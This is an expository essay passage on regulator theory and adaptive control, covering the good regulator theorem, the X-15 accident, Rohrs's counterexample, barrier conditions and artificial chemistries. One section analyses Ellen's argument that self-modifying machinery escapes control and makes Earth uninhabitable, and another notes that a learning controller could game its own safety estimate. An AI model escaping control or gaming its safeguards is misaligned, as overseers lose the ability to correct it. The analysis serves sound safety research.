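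In an optimal regulator, all the responses used for a given state must lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that the regulator sometimes used a response leading to outcome *z* and sometimes one leading to a different outcome *z*′. One of these outcomes is at least as likely overall as the other. Always choosing the response that leads to it would concentrate the outcomes and lower their entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal. We can therefore drop all but one response to each state without any loss, leaving a function from states to responses. Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

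Critics object that this is nearly trivial because the function can give the same response to every state. If one button always produces the desired outcome, the simplest optimal regulator presses it every time, and its "model" of the system has a single state. The theorem also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state directly, so it never has to infer anything about a partly hidden system, which is what people usually want a model for. And because the regulator only has to minimise entropy, one that always produces the same disastrous outcome counts as optimal.

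John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, repaired the theorem with two changes. The regulator receives evidence about the state instead of the state itself, and it has to store a summary of that evidence before it receives its task. If the range of possible tasks is wide enough, the summary must preserve every difference in the evidence that changes the probabilities of the states.

Suppose one observation gives a 40% chance that the pointer is at 0 and another gives a 60% chance. If the regulator may later have to decide whether to bet on 0 at even odds, its summary must distinguish the two observations, because it should take the bet only after the second. With enough other possible bets, the summary must contain the probability of every state given the evidence, which makes it a model in the ordinary sense. The internal model principle in control engineering is a related claim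 about controllers that cancel a persistent disturbance.

Under the repaired theorem, a regulator that rewrites its own model can freely change how it stores the probabilities, but if it discards a difference that a later task depends on, it will do worse at that task. The range of tasks determines what it has to keep. If the system can narrow that range, it has to keep less, so here too the result depends on something the system does not set for itself, in this case the range of tasks.

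Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good” Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, use the theorem to discuss world models, compressed representations that let a learning system predict its surroundings. They argue that a regulator can have too few states or too many. One with three states misses some features of a system with six, while one with twenty introduces ambiguity when the system has three. The first claim follows from counting the states, but the second is weaker, because extra states do no harm if the regulator can select the right ones.

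### Regulation at several scales

Some disturbances need a large response as well as the right one. *The Inherent Instability of Disordered Systems* (Bar-Yam, Lynch and Bar-Yam, 2018) covers these with a multiscale version of the law. Its system consists of *N* parts, each with variety *v*, arranged in groups whose members act in perfect coordination. A disturbance at scale *k* requires *k* parts to act together, so only groups of at least that size can respond. A system may therefore have enough variety overall and still fail at one scale. For example, a society of completely uncoordinated individuals could not deal with a large drought, because people have to work together to build the pipes that bring in water.

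Coordination reduces variety at smaller scales. If five people can each learn to build ten things, they can offer up to fifty kinds of small hut by working separately, but nothing larger. If they all work as one group, they can offer ten kinds of large building. Bar-Yam and colleagues define the complexity at scale *k*, C(*k*), as the total variety of all groups with at least *k* members. However the people are organised, the sum of C(*k*) over all scales is *Nv*, the number of people times the number of things each can learn to build, which is 50 here. The five separate builders have a complexity of 50 at scale 1 and zero at larger scales, while the single group has a complexity of 10 at each scale from 1 to 5.

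Bar-Yam and colleagues then apply the law to changes inside the system. They treat parts that take on new behaviour as belonging to the environment, and the rest of the system has to correct or remove them, as a body does when it destroys abnormal cells. If structure arises at a larger scale than any the system already has, nothing in the system can respond at that scale, so the new structure persists. They conclude that a completely unstructured system is inherently unstable to the formation of structure.

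They assume that some parts actually deviate from their normal behaviour and that the parts can coordinate, which the atoms of a noble gas can hardly do. They also assume that the environment does not vary so much at small scales that any large structure soon falls apart. For the more general version of the argument, which uses entropy, they also assume that certain measures of shared information are never negative, although they acknowledge that negative values exist.

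Under the argument's strict standard, any change to the system's structure counts as failure. One example is a trade network that grows out of bartering between neighbours. By this standard, the unstructured society has failed to maintain itself, even though its members may be better fed. The argument therefore doesn't show that essential variables leave their limits. It does show that a system made of many separately changing parts needs large-scale coordination to undo large-scale changes. Different groups could provide that coordination at different times, so the requirement does not by itself imply a permanent protected part.

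### Core and periphery

Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022), in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, use the law to separate the stable parts of an intelligent system from the changing ones. They call varieties that stay constant *bounded* and those that change *unbounded*. When a system is compared at two times, its *core* is the elements of its inputs and outputs that are the same at both, and its *periphery* is the rest. In their account, a neural network's core includes the general functions that pass information between layers, and its periphery includes the weights and training data. Engineers can design the core in the ordinary way, by specifying what each component should do, but they can't design the periphery this way because it depends on the environment.

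Cody and colleagues deduce from this division that if a system successfully regulates an environment whose core has more variety than the system's core, the system must be using its periphery to handle some of that variety. They also suggest tracking elements over time to see whether a response that first appeared in the periphery later settles into the core.

Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea to animals. They place DNA, which changes slowly over generations, in the core, and the connections between neurons, which change within a lifetime, in the periphery. On their account, survival means keeping disorder in the periphery from reaching the core. They also argue that as an environment's variety grows without limit, a system must eventually rely mostly on its periphery to match it. That argument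 uses the strong wording of the law, which leaves out buffering, so it holds only where buffering cannot absorb the extra variety.

The core is what stayed the same between two times. It may include both protected parts and parts that could have changed but happened not to. The difference matters for a self-modifying system because its next modification can alter the unprotected parts.

Cody and colleagues' definition can also miss a loss, because the periphery contains only elements that are present at the later time and absent at the earlier one, which excludes responses the system has deleted. Suppose the dial's regulator replaces its turn of 6 with a turn of 5. Its core is now {0, 3}, its periphery is {5}, and it still has three responses. But with turns of 0, 3 and 5, the nine disturbances lead to at least four outcomes, whereas the old set could reduce them to three.

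### Whether self-modifying machinery can stay within safe limits

In *The Control Problem*, Remmelt Ellen argues that no method could keep a sufficiently autonomous self-modifying system within limits safe for people. The argument concerns machinery that maintains itself and makes its own parts without human help, while continuing to learn new code and build new hardware. Ellen credits the technical reasoning to Forrest Landry, a systems theorist.

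To correct its effects on the world, the machinery has to detect them, model them and compare them with some standard. Ellen argues that it can do this for only a tiny share of the effects its parts have, and cites the law of requisite variety as one of several possible reasons. Meanwhile, parts whose effects happen to help them last or multiply become more common, whether or not the machinery has detected those effects. Error correction also removes some variants and keeps others, but it acts on far fewer effects than this wider selection does, so Ellen expects it to fail to contain that selection eventually.

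The final step is that machines and people need different conditions. Manufacturing chips requires extremely high temperatures, and hardware can function with little oxygen or water and among toxic chemicals. Ellen concludes that the machinery would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, whatever goals its designers first gave it.

A commenter on *The Control Problem* replied that this is a plausible danger, not a logical impossibility. The commenter argued that designers might build in the restraint that evolution gave to humans, and that a superhuman system might be robust enough that no one would expect it to fail even over geological time. The commenter also cited India, where most Hindus still refuse to eat cattle, as an example of a more intelligent species restraining itself. Ellen rejected the comparison because it doesn't involve self-sufficient machinery with physical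 needs unlike ours, and added that practical impossibility alone would be reason enough to restrict AI development.

How long the restraint can last depends on how the risk changes. If each modification had a fixed 1% chance of causing a disaster, the system would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through a thousand modifications. But if the chance of disaster fell from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, the system would have an even chance of never failing, however many modifications it made. Ellen therefore needs the claim that the risk can't fall fast enough for the restraint to last, because "given enough time" is not an argument by itself.

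In another reply, a critic said that toy worlds would refute the general claim that no self-modifying learning system can guarantee anything about its future decisions. The rule x → *r*x(1−x) provides such a world, since x stays between 0 and 1 however a learner resets *r* between 0 and 4. So the claim is false as a statement about all possible systems. However, this toy world works because we have stipulated that nothing can push *r* above 4. Ellen can accept the example and still deny that real machinery could have such a limit.

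One reader of the related post *Designing for Perpetual Control* objected that humanity also seems to be a system that never stops learning, so the same logic would apply to humanity's control of itself. This gives some reason to doubt the argument, but human history is a single case and is still unfolding.

The law can settle one part of this dispute, which is whether a system has too few responses for the disturbances it faces. If there are a million disturbances and a thousand responses, the law's condition holds, and there is no buffering, then at least a thousand different outcomes are possible. If only a hundred outcomes are safe, no design can guarantee safety, however intelligent the system is. If a thousand or more are safe, the law does not rule out a guarantee.

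We can't tell which of these cases applies from Ellen's premise that the machinery's effects greatly outnumber its corrections. Many effects may never reach the variables that matter to people, others may need the same correction, and buffering may absorb more of them, as it does for the bacterium with two actions. To prove impossibility from the law, Ellen would have to count the differences that remain after all this and compare them with the available responses. Ellen's critics can't use the law to prove that control is possible either, since it gives only a necessary condition. Counting disturbances and responses also can't settle the claim about selection, which depends on whether harmful variants spread faster than the machinery can remove them.

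## Adaptive controllers and the assumptions that keep them stable

An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs. Unlike the homeostat, it computes these adjustments from its measured error. Engineers began developing adaptive controllers in the 1950s, mainly for aircraft, which respond very differently to the same control movement at different speeds and altitudes. They later proved that some of these controllers keep their errors bounded, and then learned from failures how much they had assumed in the proofs.

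### The MIT rule

Engineers call the system under control the *plant*. In a common design, they specify a *reference model*, a small simulated system that responds to commands as the plant should. If y is the plant's output and yₘ is the model's, the *tracking error* is e = y − yₘ. The controller adjusts a parameter θ to reduce this error.

Whitaker, Yamron and Kezer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed an early rule for doing this, now known as the MIT rule:

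dθ/dt = −γ e ∂e/∂θ

The derivative ∂e/∂θ is the rate at which the error changes as θ increases. The rule moves θ in the direction that reduces e², at a speed set by the positive constant γ.

Take a plant that obeys dy/dt = −y + kθr, where r is the command and k is a gain the engineer doesn't know. Suppose k is 1 and the reference model is dyₘ/dt = −yₘ + r, so the correct value of θ is 1. If θ is constant, ∂e/∂θ settles to kyₘ, so the rule becomes dθ/dt = −γeyₘ, with k absorbed into γ. The error obeys de/dt = −e + (θ − 1)r.

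If the command stays at 1, the error dies away for every positive γ. If the command instead switches between +1 and −1 every second, yₘ keeps its old sign for about 0.38 seconds after each switch because the model lags behind the command. During that time, the rule moves θ the wrong way. For example, if θ is too large and the command has just become positive, the error rises while yₘ is still negative, and a positive error then increases θ further.

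With γ = 1, θ hardly moves in 0.38 seconds, and the error shrinks by about 7% a second on average. With γ = 100, the error grows by about two-thirds every second, without limit. The derivation of the rule treated θ as constant when calculating its effect on the error. This is a fair approximation only if θ changes slowly, and the rule doesn't ensure that it does. Both e and yₘ grow in proportion to the command, so a command ten times as large has the same effect as multiplying γ by a hundred. An engineer could therefore find the controller stable in tests with small commands, then lose control of the system when giving it a large one.

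### The X-15 accident

Engineers flew adaptive controllers before they had stability proofs for them. The X-15-3, one of three X-15 rocket planes that the United States flew between 1959 and 1968, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. It adjusted its own gain, which determined how far the control surfaces moved for a given error.

The MH-96 used a different method from the MIT rule. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. The designers therefore did not need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately in advance. Pilots found the X-15 with the MH-96 better than the other two for flights out of the atmosphere, partly because the controller damped unwanted motion earlier in re-entry.

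The method relied on the size of the oscillation in a narrow frequency band to show how close the loop was to instability. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe two ways this measure could mislead. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements all contain some oscillation in that band, so they could lower the gain unnecessarily. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, so the gain rose too far. In their experience, the gain was usually away from its intended value, but only extreme deviations mattered.

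On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up during its sixty-fifth flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe it as the first and only aerospace flight accident to kill a crew member in a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The controller contributed to the accident, but something else failed first.

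Barshi, Statler and Orr describe the sequence of events in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, electrical arcing from an experiment in a wingtip pod began to disturb the aircraft's systems. Nobody had tested the experiment under flight conditions. Warning lights came on, and Adams reported them. During a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre the aircraft began to drift slowly to the right, but ground control kept telling him his heading was good. Near the top of the flight he switched to a manual stick for the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air. His inputs suggest he was reading an instrument as if it were in its normal mode, when it was in another.

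Adams reported a spin at 10:34:01. The aircraft came out of it at 10:34:30, upside down and diving at 45°. At 10:34:37 the MH-96 went into a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth as far and as fast as they could go, and 17 seconds later the aircraft began to break up.

The joint Air Force–NASA board that investigated the accident judged that Adams had confused the roll and yaw indications and let the aircraft yaw by 90° or more, possibly because he misread the display, was distracted or had vertigo. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the design of the aircraft's systems and on ground control, which failed to alert him to the malfunctions. They think the flight could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted it when the problems appeared. They also conclude that the controller's oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft,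 and that Adams would probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96 when he took manual control.

The oscillation shows that the controller depended on how fast the actuators could move the control surfaces. Their limit was 26° a second, so if the controller commanded faster movement, the correction arrived too late. Pitch and roll also used the same surfaces, so saturation in one could remove control of the other, as NASA explains.

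Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, give the controller a larger role. They simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the surfaces that control both pitch and roll. The simulation reproduced the drift, the spin and the oscillating gains. With a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft completed the flight despite the same failure. They conclude that such a controller would have made all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safe. The simulation doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because they assumed the 80% loss and because their simulated aircraft, unlike the real one, never recovered from the spin.

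### A Lyapunov function for the same system

Engineers design the modern controller's adjustment rule together with a proof of its stability. The proof uses a *Lyapunov function* V, which assigns each state a number that never increases as the system moves. V is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. A similar function gives switched systems their safe sets.

In the first-order example, the state includes θ as well as the error, because both change. Let θ* be the unknown correct value of the parameter, and suppose k is positive. A suitable function is

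V = ½e² + (k/2γ)(θ − θ*)²

The error obeys de/dt = −e + k(θ − θ*)r, so V changes at the rate

dV/dt = −e² + k(θ − θ*)(er + (1/γ) dθ/dt)

The first term can only reduce V. The second could have either sign, and it contains θ*, which the engineer doesn't know. But the engineer can choose dθ/dt, and setting dθ/dt = −γer makes the second term zero whatever θ* is. Then dV/dt = −e², which is never positive.

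The new law differs from the MIT rule only in using the command r instead of the model's output yₘ. This removes the delay that made θ move the wrong way. The new law is stable for every positive γ and every bounded command, including the switching command that made the MIT rule unstable.

Since V never increases, the error never exceeds √(2V₀), where V₀ is the initial value of V. For example, with k = 1 and γ = 100, if the error starts at zero and θ starts at 0 instead of at θ* = 1, then V₀ is 0.005 and the error never exceeds 0.1. The integral of e² over all time is at most V₀, and the error cannot change arbitrarily fast if the command is bounded, so the error converges to zero. θ may never reach θ*, however. If the command is zero, the controller gets no information about k and leaves θ unchanged.

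*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) notes that the MIT rule was, in hindsight, based on a partial Lyapunov function, because it included only the performance error. A full Lyapunov function also includes the error in θ. During adjustment, e² may rise for a while, as long as the error in θ falls enough to offset the rise.

*Adaptive Control* (2024) traces the first designs of this kind to Butchart and Shackcloth and to Parks, both in 1966. Controllers for more complicated plants took much longer. Full proofs for two main families of adaptive controllers appeared only at the end of the 1970s. These proofs held only under ideal conditions.

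### What the proof takes for granted

The derivation allows θ to change at any speed and by any amount, but it needs several other things to stay true while θ changes:

- The plant is linear and its unknown parameters are constant. If k or θ* changes, dV/dt gains extra terms that may be positive.
- The engineer knows the sign of k. If k is negative, the same law makes the error in θ grow.
- No outside disturbance enters the plant or the measurements.
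- The actuators deliver whatever the controller commands.
- The engineer knows an upper limit on the plant's *order*, which is the number of variables in its state, and also its *relative degree*, which is roughly the number of steps of lag between the input and the output.
- The plant has no unstable internal motion that the output fails to show.

The last two of these six conditions follow from the equation in the simple example, but are separate assumptions for larger plants. The controller enforces none of the six, and most are facts about the plant and its surroundings. The adjustment law must also stay fixed, because the proof would no longer apply if the controller replaced it with the MIT rule.

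### Rohrs's counterexample

In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues asked what happens when the plant has lag that the engineer left out of the model. Every physical system has some unmodeled lag, because no model is accurate at very high frequencies. They corrected errors in their simulations in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983).

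In the example, the engineer believes that the plant is first-order, with dy/dt = −y + 2u, where u is the control signal. In the notation of control theory its transfer function is 2/(s + 1). The real plant is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The design neglects the second factor. This looks harmless because the factor's gain is 1 for constant signals and its transient response dies away in a fraction of a second. The reference model is 3/(s + 3). The control signal is u = kᵣr + kᵧy, and the controller adjusts both gains by the Lyapunov method, with dkᵣ/dt = −γer and dkᵧ/dt = −γey.

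In the engineer's model of the plant, making kᵧ more negative always makes the output settle faster. For the real plant, a calculation with fixed gains shows that the loop becomes unstable once kᵧ falls below about −17, and the adjustment law does not prevent kᵧ from falling that far.

Rohrs and colleagues started the gains at kᵣ = 1.14 and kᵧ = −0.65, which are safe if held constant, and tried several commands and disturbances:

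| Command | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | Constant, 3.0 | Output settles for a long time, then becomes unstable |

At 16.1 radians a second, the real plant's output lags the control signal by half a cycle, so a correction at that frequency pushes the output in the wrong direction. The oscillation and the gains grew together until the loop became unstable, although the gains would still have been safe if they had stopped changing. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the four-state machine, where R1 and R2 were each safe from state d but one followed by the other was not.

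The last two rows show *parameter drift*, which does not need a special frequency. When the command is zero, the reference model's output is also zero, so the error equals the measured output. The law for the feedback gain is then dkᵧ/dt = −γe². This is never positive, so any persistent error moves kᵧ steadily towards −17 and beyond. There is no warning in the output, because stronger feedback usually keeps it closer to zero until the loop becomes unstable.

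The effect is only slightly less obvious when the command is constant. Suppose the disturbance leaves an oscillation n in the measured output. The command gain kᵣ stops drifting once the average error is zero. But the error and the measured output both contain n, so the average of ey is then the average of n². This is positive, so kᵧ keeps drifting in the same direction. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. Halving that disturbance therefore makes instability take four times as long, but does not prevent it.

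Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) concluded in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that engineers could not use existing adaptive algorithms with confidence in practical designs. When *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* printed the paper, the editor noted that it had caused much discussion for years and added a commentary by Karl Åström.

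The first row of the table is the weakest evidence because a designer can keep commands at 16.1 radians a second out of the system, as Rohrs and colleagues acknowledge, but can't keep out all disturbances. They also report that filtering the error doesn't help, since it only lowers the dangerous frequency. But their conclusion applies to the algorithms as they stood, which had nothing to stop the drift.

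### Projection, dead zones and leakage

The IEEE Control Systems Society's timeline of adaptive control (2021) lists various robustness modifications after Rohrs's example. Three of the best known each add something fixed to the adjustment law.

*Projection* confines the parameters to a fixed range. In Rohrs's example, the designer might keep kᵧ between −10 and 0. If the adaptive law would move it past −10, the controller holds it there. The Lyapunov argument still holds as long as the correct value lies inside the range, because the blocked movement would only have taken the parameter further from it. The designer therefore needs to know a range that contains the correct value and excludes the dangerous ones. Even then, gains that are safe when fixed may not be safe while they change, so projection needs its own proof. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues give one in *Trustable Autonomous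 Systems Using Adaptive Control* for linear plants with neglected dynamics, where the controller can measure the plant's entire state.

A *dead zone* stops adaptation while the error is small. If we add a disturbance d to the first-order example, dV/dt becomes −e² + ed. If d never exceeds some limit D in size, V cannot increase while the error is larger than D, so the controller adapts only then. Inside the dead zone, θ is constant and cannot drift, and the error is at most D. However, the controller will never remove an error smaller than D, and the drift can return if the disturbance is larger than the designer assumed.

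*Leakage* pulls the parameter back towards a fixed value, such as zero in dθ/dt = −γer − σθ. The pull strengthens as θ drifts further, which keeps θ bounded even when no limit on the disturbance is known. But leakage also pulls the parameter away from its correct value when there is no disturbance. In the first-order example with a constant command of 1, γ = 1 and σ = 0.1, θ settles at about 0.91 instead of 1, and the output stays about 9% too low.

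Each remedy limits how freely the controller can adapt. Projection and dead zones also require the designer to know something about the plant or its disturbances in advance. Leakage requires less knowledge, but its guarantee against neglected dynamics holds only if those dynamics are weak or fast enough.

### How little the designer has to know

In 1983 Roger Nussbaum showed that one of the listed assumptions, that the sign of the gain is known, is unnecessary for a first-order plant. Without the sign, the correct direction to push the plant is unknown, so Nussbaum's controller pushes in each direction in turn, harder each time.

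A simple version of his method controls dx/dt = ax + bu, where a and b are unknown constants and b isn't zero. The controller uses

u = k² cos(k) x, with dk/dt = x²

The number k can only increase, and it increases faster when x is far from zero. As k increases, cos(k) changes sign repeatedly and k² makes the action stronger. Whatever the sign of b, k keeps reaching ranges where the action is strong enough and in the right direction.

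The proof uses the fact that x² equals dk/dt. Multiplying the equation for x by x and integrating, with k starting at zero and x at x₀, gives

½x² = ½x₀² + ak + b(k² sin k + 2k cos k − 2 sin k)

If k grew without bound, the term bk² sin k would eventually make the right-hand side negative, whatever the sign of b. But the left-hand side can't be negative, so k must stay bounded. The integral of x² over all time is therefore finite, and x goes to zero.

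The guarantee allows x to grow large before it dies away. With a = 1, b = 1 and x starting at 1, x peaks at about 2.3. With b = −1, it peaks at about 7.1. A more unstable plant, with a = 10 and b = −1, has a peak of about 21. The peak depends on a and b, which the designer doesn't know, so nobody can predict it. The theorem guarantees that x has some finite bound, but not that x stays inside a given acceptable set B, such as all x between −5 and 5.

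The result also assumes no disturbance. A constant disturbance keeps x from staying at zero, so k never stops increasing. Eventually k passes through values at which the action has the wrong sign, and the wrong action is stronger each time.

Bengt Mårtensson went much further in 1985, showing that for linear plants with constant parameters, it is enough to know the order of some regulator that would stabilise the plant. The designer doesn't need to know the plant's own order, its relative degree or the sign of its gain. For instance, if a regulator with two internal variables would work, the controller can search along a path that comes arbitrarily close to every regulator of that order.

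The controller moves along the path at a rate that depends on the accumulated size of the plant's inputs and outputs. While the current regulator fails, the signals grow and the search continues. The controller stays near each candidate for longer and longer, measured in accumulated signal. Eventually it stays near a good one long enough for the signals to go to zero, so the accumulated total stops growing and the search ends.

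This resembles the homeostat's search, except that Mårtensson's controller is guaranteed to succeed if a suitable regulator exists. The guarantee is useless for most practical purposes, because the plant is unstable under most of the regulators the search tries. Suppose the accumulated signal has to grow tenfold before the controller abandons each regulator, and the twentieth regulator is the first that works. The total will have grown by a factor of about 10¹⁹ before the search ends, and any real machine would have broken long before that.

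If "bounded" means only that the signals don't grow without limit, the two theorems show how little has to stay fixed. The plant has to be linear and constant, a suitable regulator has to exist, and the search rule can't change. Keeping the state within limits chosen in advance requires considerably more than these conditions.

### The internal model principle

Some requirements concern the controller's own structure. In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the *internal model principle* for linear systems. It covers regulators that must completely cancel a persistent disturbance, even when the plant's parameters change slightly. Such a regulator must feed back the variable it regulates, and its feedback loop must contain a model of the process that generates the disturbance.

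For example, suppose dy/dt = −y + u + d, where d is an unknown constant disturbance and y should be zero. A regulator that pushes back in proportion to the error, with u = −Ky, leaves a permanent error of d/(1 + K), which shrinks as K grows but never reaches zero.

Suppose the regulator contains an integrator, a variable z that accumulates the error, with dz/dt = y and u = −z. The system can be at rest only if dz/dt is zero, so y must be zero, whatever d is. This stays true if the plant's coefficients change, provided the loop remains stable. The integrator is the model of the constant disturbance because its output is constant when it has no input. To cancel a disturbance that oscillates at 8 radians a second, the loop would need a component that can oscillate at that frequency by itself.

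If the disturbance d is known, a regulator without an integrator can cancel it equally well by setting u = −d. But if the plant's response to u is 1% weaker than expected, this leaves an error of 1% of d. That is why the internal model principle applies only to regulators that must tolerate changes in the plant.

A self-modifying regulator can therefore change its integrator's speed or implementation, but it can't remove the integrator and still cancel the disturbance robustly. Even adding a small leak, so that dz/dt = y − 0.01z, brings back an error of about 1% of d. Nothing physically prevents the regulator from making these changes, but every modification has to preserve the property of integration if the regulator is to keep cancelling the disturbance robustly.

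The principle is more specific than the good regulator theorem, since it specifies which process the model must represent and where the model must be. It is also narrower, because it does not apply to a system that only needs to keep y within 5% of d, which can do so with K = 19 and no integrator.

### Barrier conditions

When the goal is only to stay inside a set, a *barrier condition* states directly what every action must satisfy. We describe the acceptable set by a function h that is positive inside it, zero on its edge and negative outside. The condition is

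dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive constant α. Far inside the set h is large, so the state may approach the edge quickly. The closer it gets, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge itself h may not decrease at all. If the condition always holds, h is never less than its starting value multiplied by e^(−αt), where e here is the base of natural logarithms. That number is positive, so a state that starts inside the set never leaves it.

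A Lyapunov function has to fall, or at least not rise, everywhere in the region it covers. The barrier condition allows h to fall as long as it doesn't fall too fast, so the controller can move the system freely inside the set. This lets engineers use the barrier condition to supervise a learning controller without knowing how it learns.

Suppose a vehicle's position x must not exceed 1, and that dx/dt = u + d, where u is the speed that the controller chooses and d is a disturbance no larger than D. With h = 1 − x, the barrier condition holds for every such disturbance if

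u ≤ α(1 − x) − D

A filter between the controller and the motor can enforce this by reducing any u that is too large. With α = 2 and D = 0.1, the filter allows speeds up to 0.9 when x is 0.5, but only up to 0.1 when x is 0.9. The controller can rewrite itself completely at any time, and x will still not exceed 1.

The filter and the facts it relies on must then stay fixed. If the disturbance is actually 0.3, a controller that always commands the highest permitted speed will bring the vehicle to rest at x = 1.1, outside the set. The motor must also be able to deliver the reduced speed, including negative speeds when x is close to 1.

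A fixed D has to cover the worst disturbance the designer can imagine, which often makes the filter too cautious. A learning controller could estimate D from experience and lower it as evidence accumulates. The barrier argument still holds as long as the true disturbance never exceeds the current estimate. But a controller that learns from the vehicle's progress alone would be rewarded for setting D too low, because a smaller D always permits a higher speed. To keep the guarantee while D changes, the designer must restrict how the controller can revise it, for example by requiring a statistical test on measured disturbances that the controller cannot alter.

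## Populations of programs that rewrite one another

In some computer experiments, programs act on one another, and any of them may disappear or turn into something else. These experiments are the hardest cases for the view that bounded behaviour needs a designed invariant, because stable patterns appear that nobody designed. To judge how much of the bounded behaviour these patterns explain, we have to separate their effects from those of the limits the experimenters imposed.

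### An artificial chemistry of functions

The theory of natural selection starts from organisms that already exist. In *The Arrival of the Fittest*, Fontana and Buss (1994) wanted to explain how biological organisation first arises. In their model, AlChemy (short for Algorithmic Chemistry), a molecule is a mathematical function and a chemical reaction is one function acting on another.

The functions are expressions in the lambda calculus, a notation in which any function can take any other as its input. For example, λx.x is the identity function, which returns its input, and λx.λy.x takes two inputs in turn and returns the first. To apply a function to an input, we delete the first λ with its variable and replace that variable with the input wherever it occurs in the rest. We repeat this until there is nothing left to apply, and call the result the *normal form*.

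A run starts with 1,000 different random functions. The simulation picks two at random, applies the first to the second and reduces the result to normal form. It keeps both original functions, adds the new one, and then removes one function at random to keep the total at 1,000. A function therefore lasts only if reactions keep producing it.

Some expressions never reach a normal form. The function λx.(x)x applies its input to itself, so applying it to itself reproduces the same expression forever. No general method can identify all such cases in advance. Fontana and Buss therefore abandon a reaction after 10,000 steps, or when the expression grows beyond 4,000 characters.

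Runs that allowed copying usually ended with a small set of functions that copied themselves or one another, and often with only a single self-copier. Adding a few random functions to a set of several copiers typically reduced it to one copier.

They then banned copying by having the simulation discard any product identical to either of the two functions that reacted. The population now settled into self-maintaining collections, in which no member copies itself but reactions among the members produce every member. In *What would be conserved if "the tape were played twice"?* (1994), they argue that both outcomes are generic to this abstract chemistry and so would reappear if the process started over.

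### A worked reaction

The simplest collection they found consists of functions that take several inputs and return one of them. Let P(i, j) be the function that takes i inputs and returns the jth, so λx.λy.x is P(2, 1). Two laws cover all the reactions:

- If j is greater than 1, P(i, j) acting on anything gives P(i−1, j−1).
- If i is greater than 1, P(i, 1) acting on P(k, l) gives P(k+i−1, l+i−1).

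The first law holds because P(i, j) ignores its first input when j is greater than 1, so supplying that input leaves a function with one fewer input. In the second law, P(i, 1) keeps its first input, P(k, l), and ignores the next i−1, so the result is P(k, l) preceded by i−1 ignored inputs.

Suppose the population contains only P(2, 1). When one copy acts on another, λx.λy.x becomes λy.(λx.λy.x), which takes three inputs and returns the second. This is P(3, 2). Further reactions produce the following:

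| Acting function | Function it acts on | Product |
|---|---|---|
| P(2, 1) | P(2, 1) | P(3, 2) |
| P(3, 2) | P(3, 2) | P(2, 1) |
| P(2, 1) | P(3, 2) | P(4, 3) |
| P(4, 3) | P(2, 1) | P(3, 2) |
| P(3, 2) | P(2, 1) | P(2, 1), discarded as a copy |

If every P(2, 1) disappeared, the remaining P(3, 2)s would make new ones, and the reverse is also true.

In every function here, the number of inputs is one more than the position of the input it returns. Both laws preserve this difference, since one lowers the two numbers by 1 and the other raises them both by i−1. By induction, the population always stays in this family, whichever functions interact and whichever ones the simulation removes. The preserved difference follows from the rules of the lambda calculus, though no component enforces it and nobody designed it. The proof covers infinitely many functions without listing them.

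Fontana and Buss call a population indestructible once it has reduced to a single family of this kind. Other self-maintaining collections are less secure, and some that last a very long time can still die, either because too much is randomly removed at once or because the reactions slowly lead to a state in which no collision produces anything. The outcome also depends on history, because an unrelated function that was present earlier may have started a second family before it disappeared. When several families coexist, all but one eventually disappear by chance.

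### Repeating the experiment

*Emergence of Self-Reproducing Metabolisms as Recursive Algorithms in an Artificial Chemistry* (2021) objects that AlChemy reached each level of organisation only after outside intervention. The ban on copying is an obvious example. If complex collections need the ban, the experimenter has designed part of what makes them stable.

Mathis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Organization in Computation & Chemistry*, reran the original code with small changes for modern computers. In 1,000 runs with copying allowed, many populations ended with only a few kinds of function, as expected, but some kept tens or hundreds. One settled at about 380 kinds and was unaffected when the researchers repeatedly added 100 random functions. So banning copying makes complex collections more likely, but they can arise without the ban.

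Mathis and colleagues also tried to destroy these collections by replacing most of their functions with the identity function. Even after 90% had been replaced, most populations did not collapse within a million further collisions. One reason is that the identity function copies whatever it acts on, so it copies the surviving functions as well as itself. However, they counted a population as surviving if it contained any function other than the identity, and the survivors often bore little resemblance to the original collection. The test therefore shows that most populations resisted being reduced to the identity function alone, but not that their organisation survived.

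Smaller disturbances had mixed effects. With copying banned, the researchers either replaced ten functions with random ones or changed only the order in which the functions interacted. One collection returned to almost the same membership after either change. Another sometimes recovered from the replacement, but when the order changed, it drifted to a different membership and stayed there.

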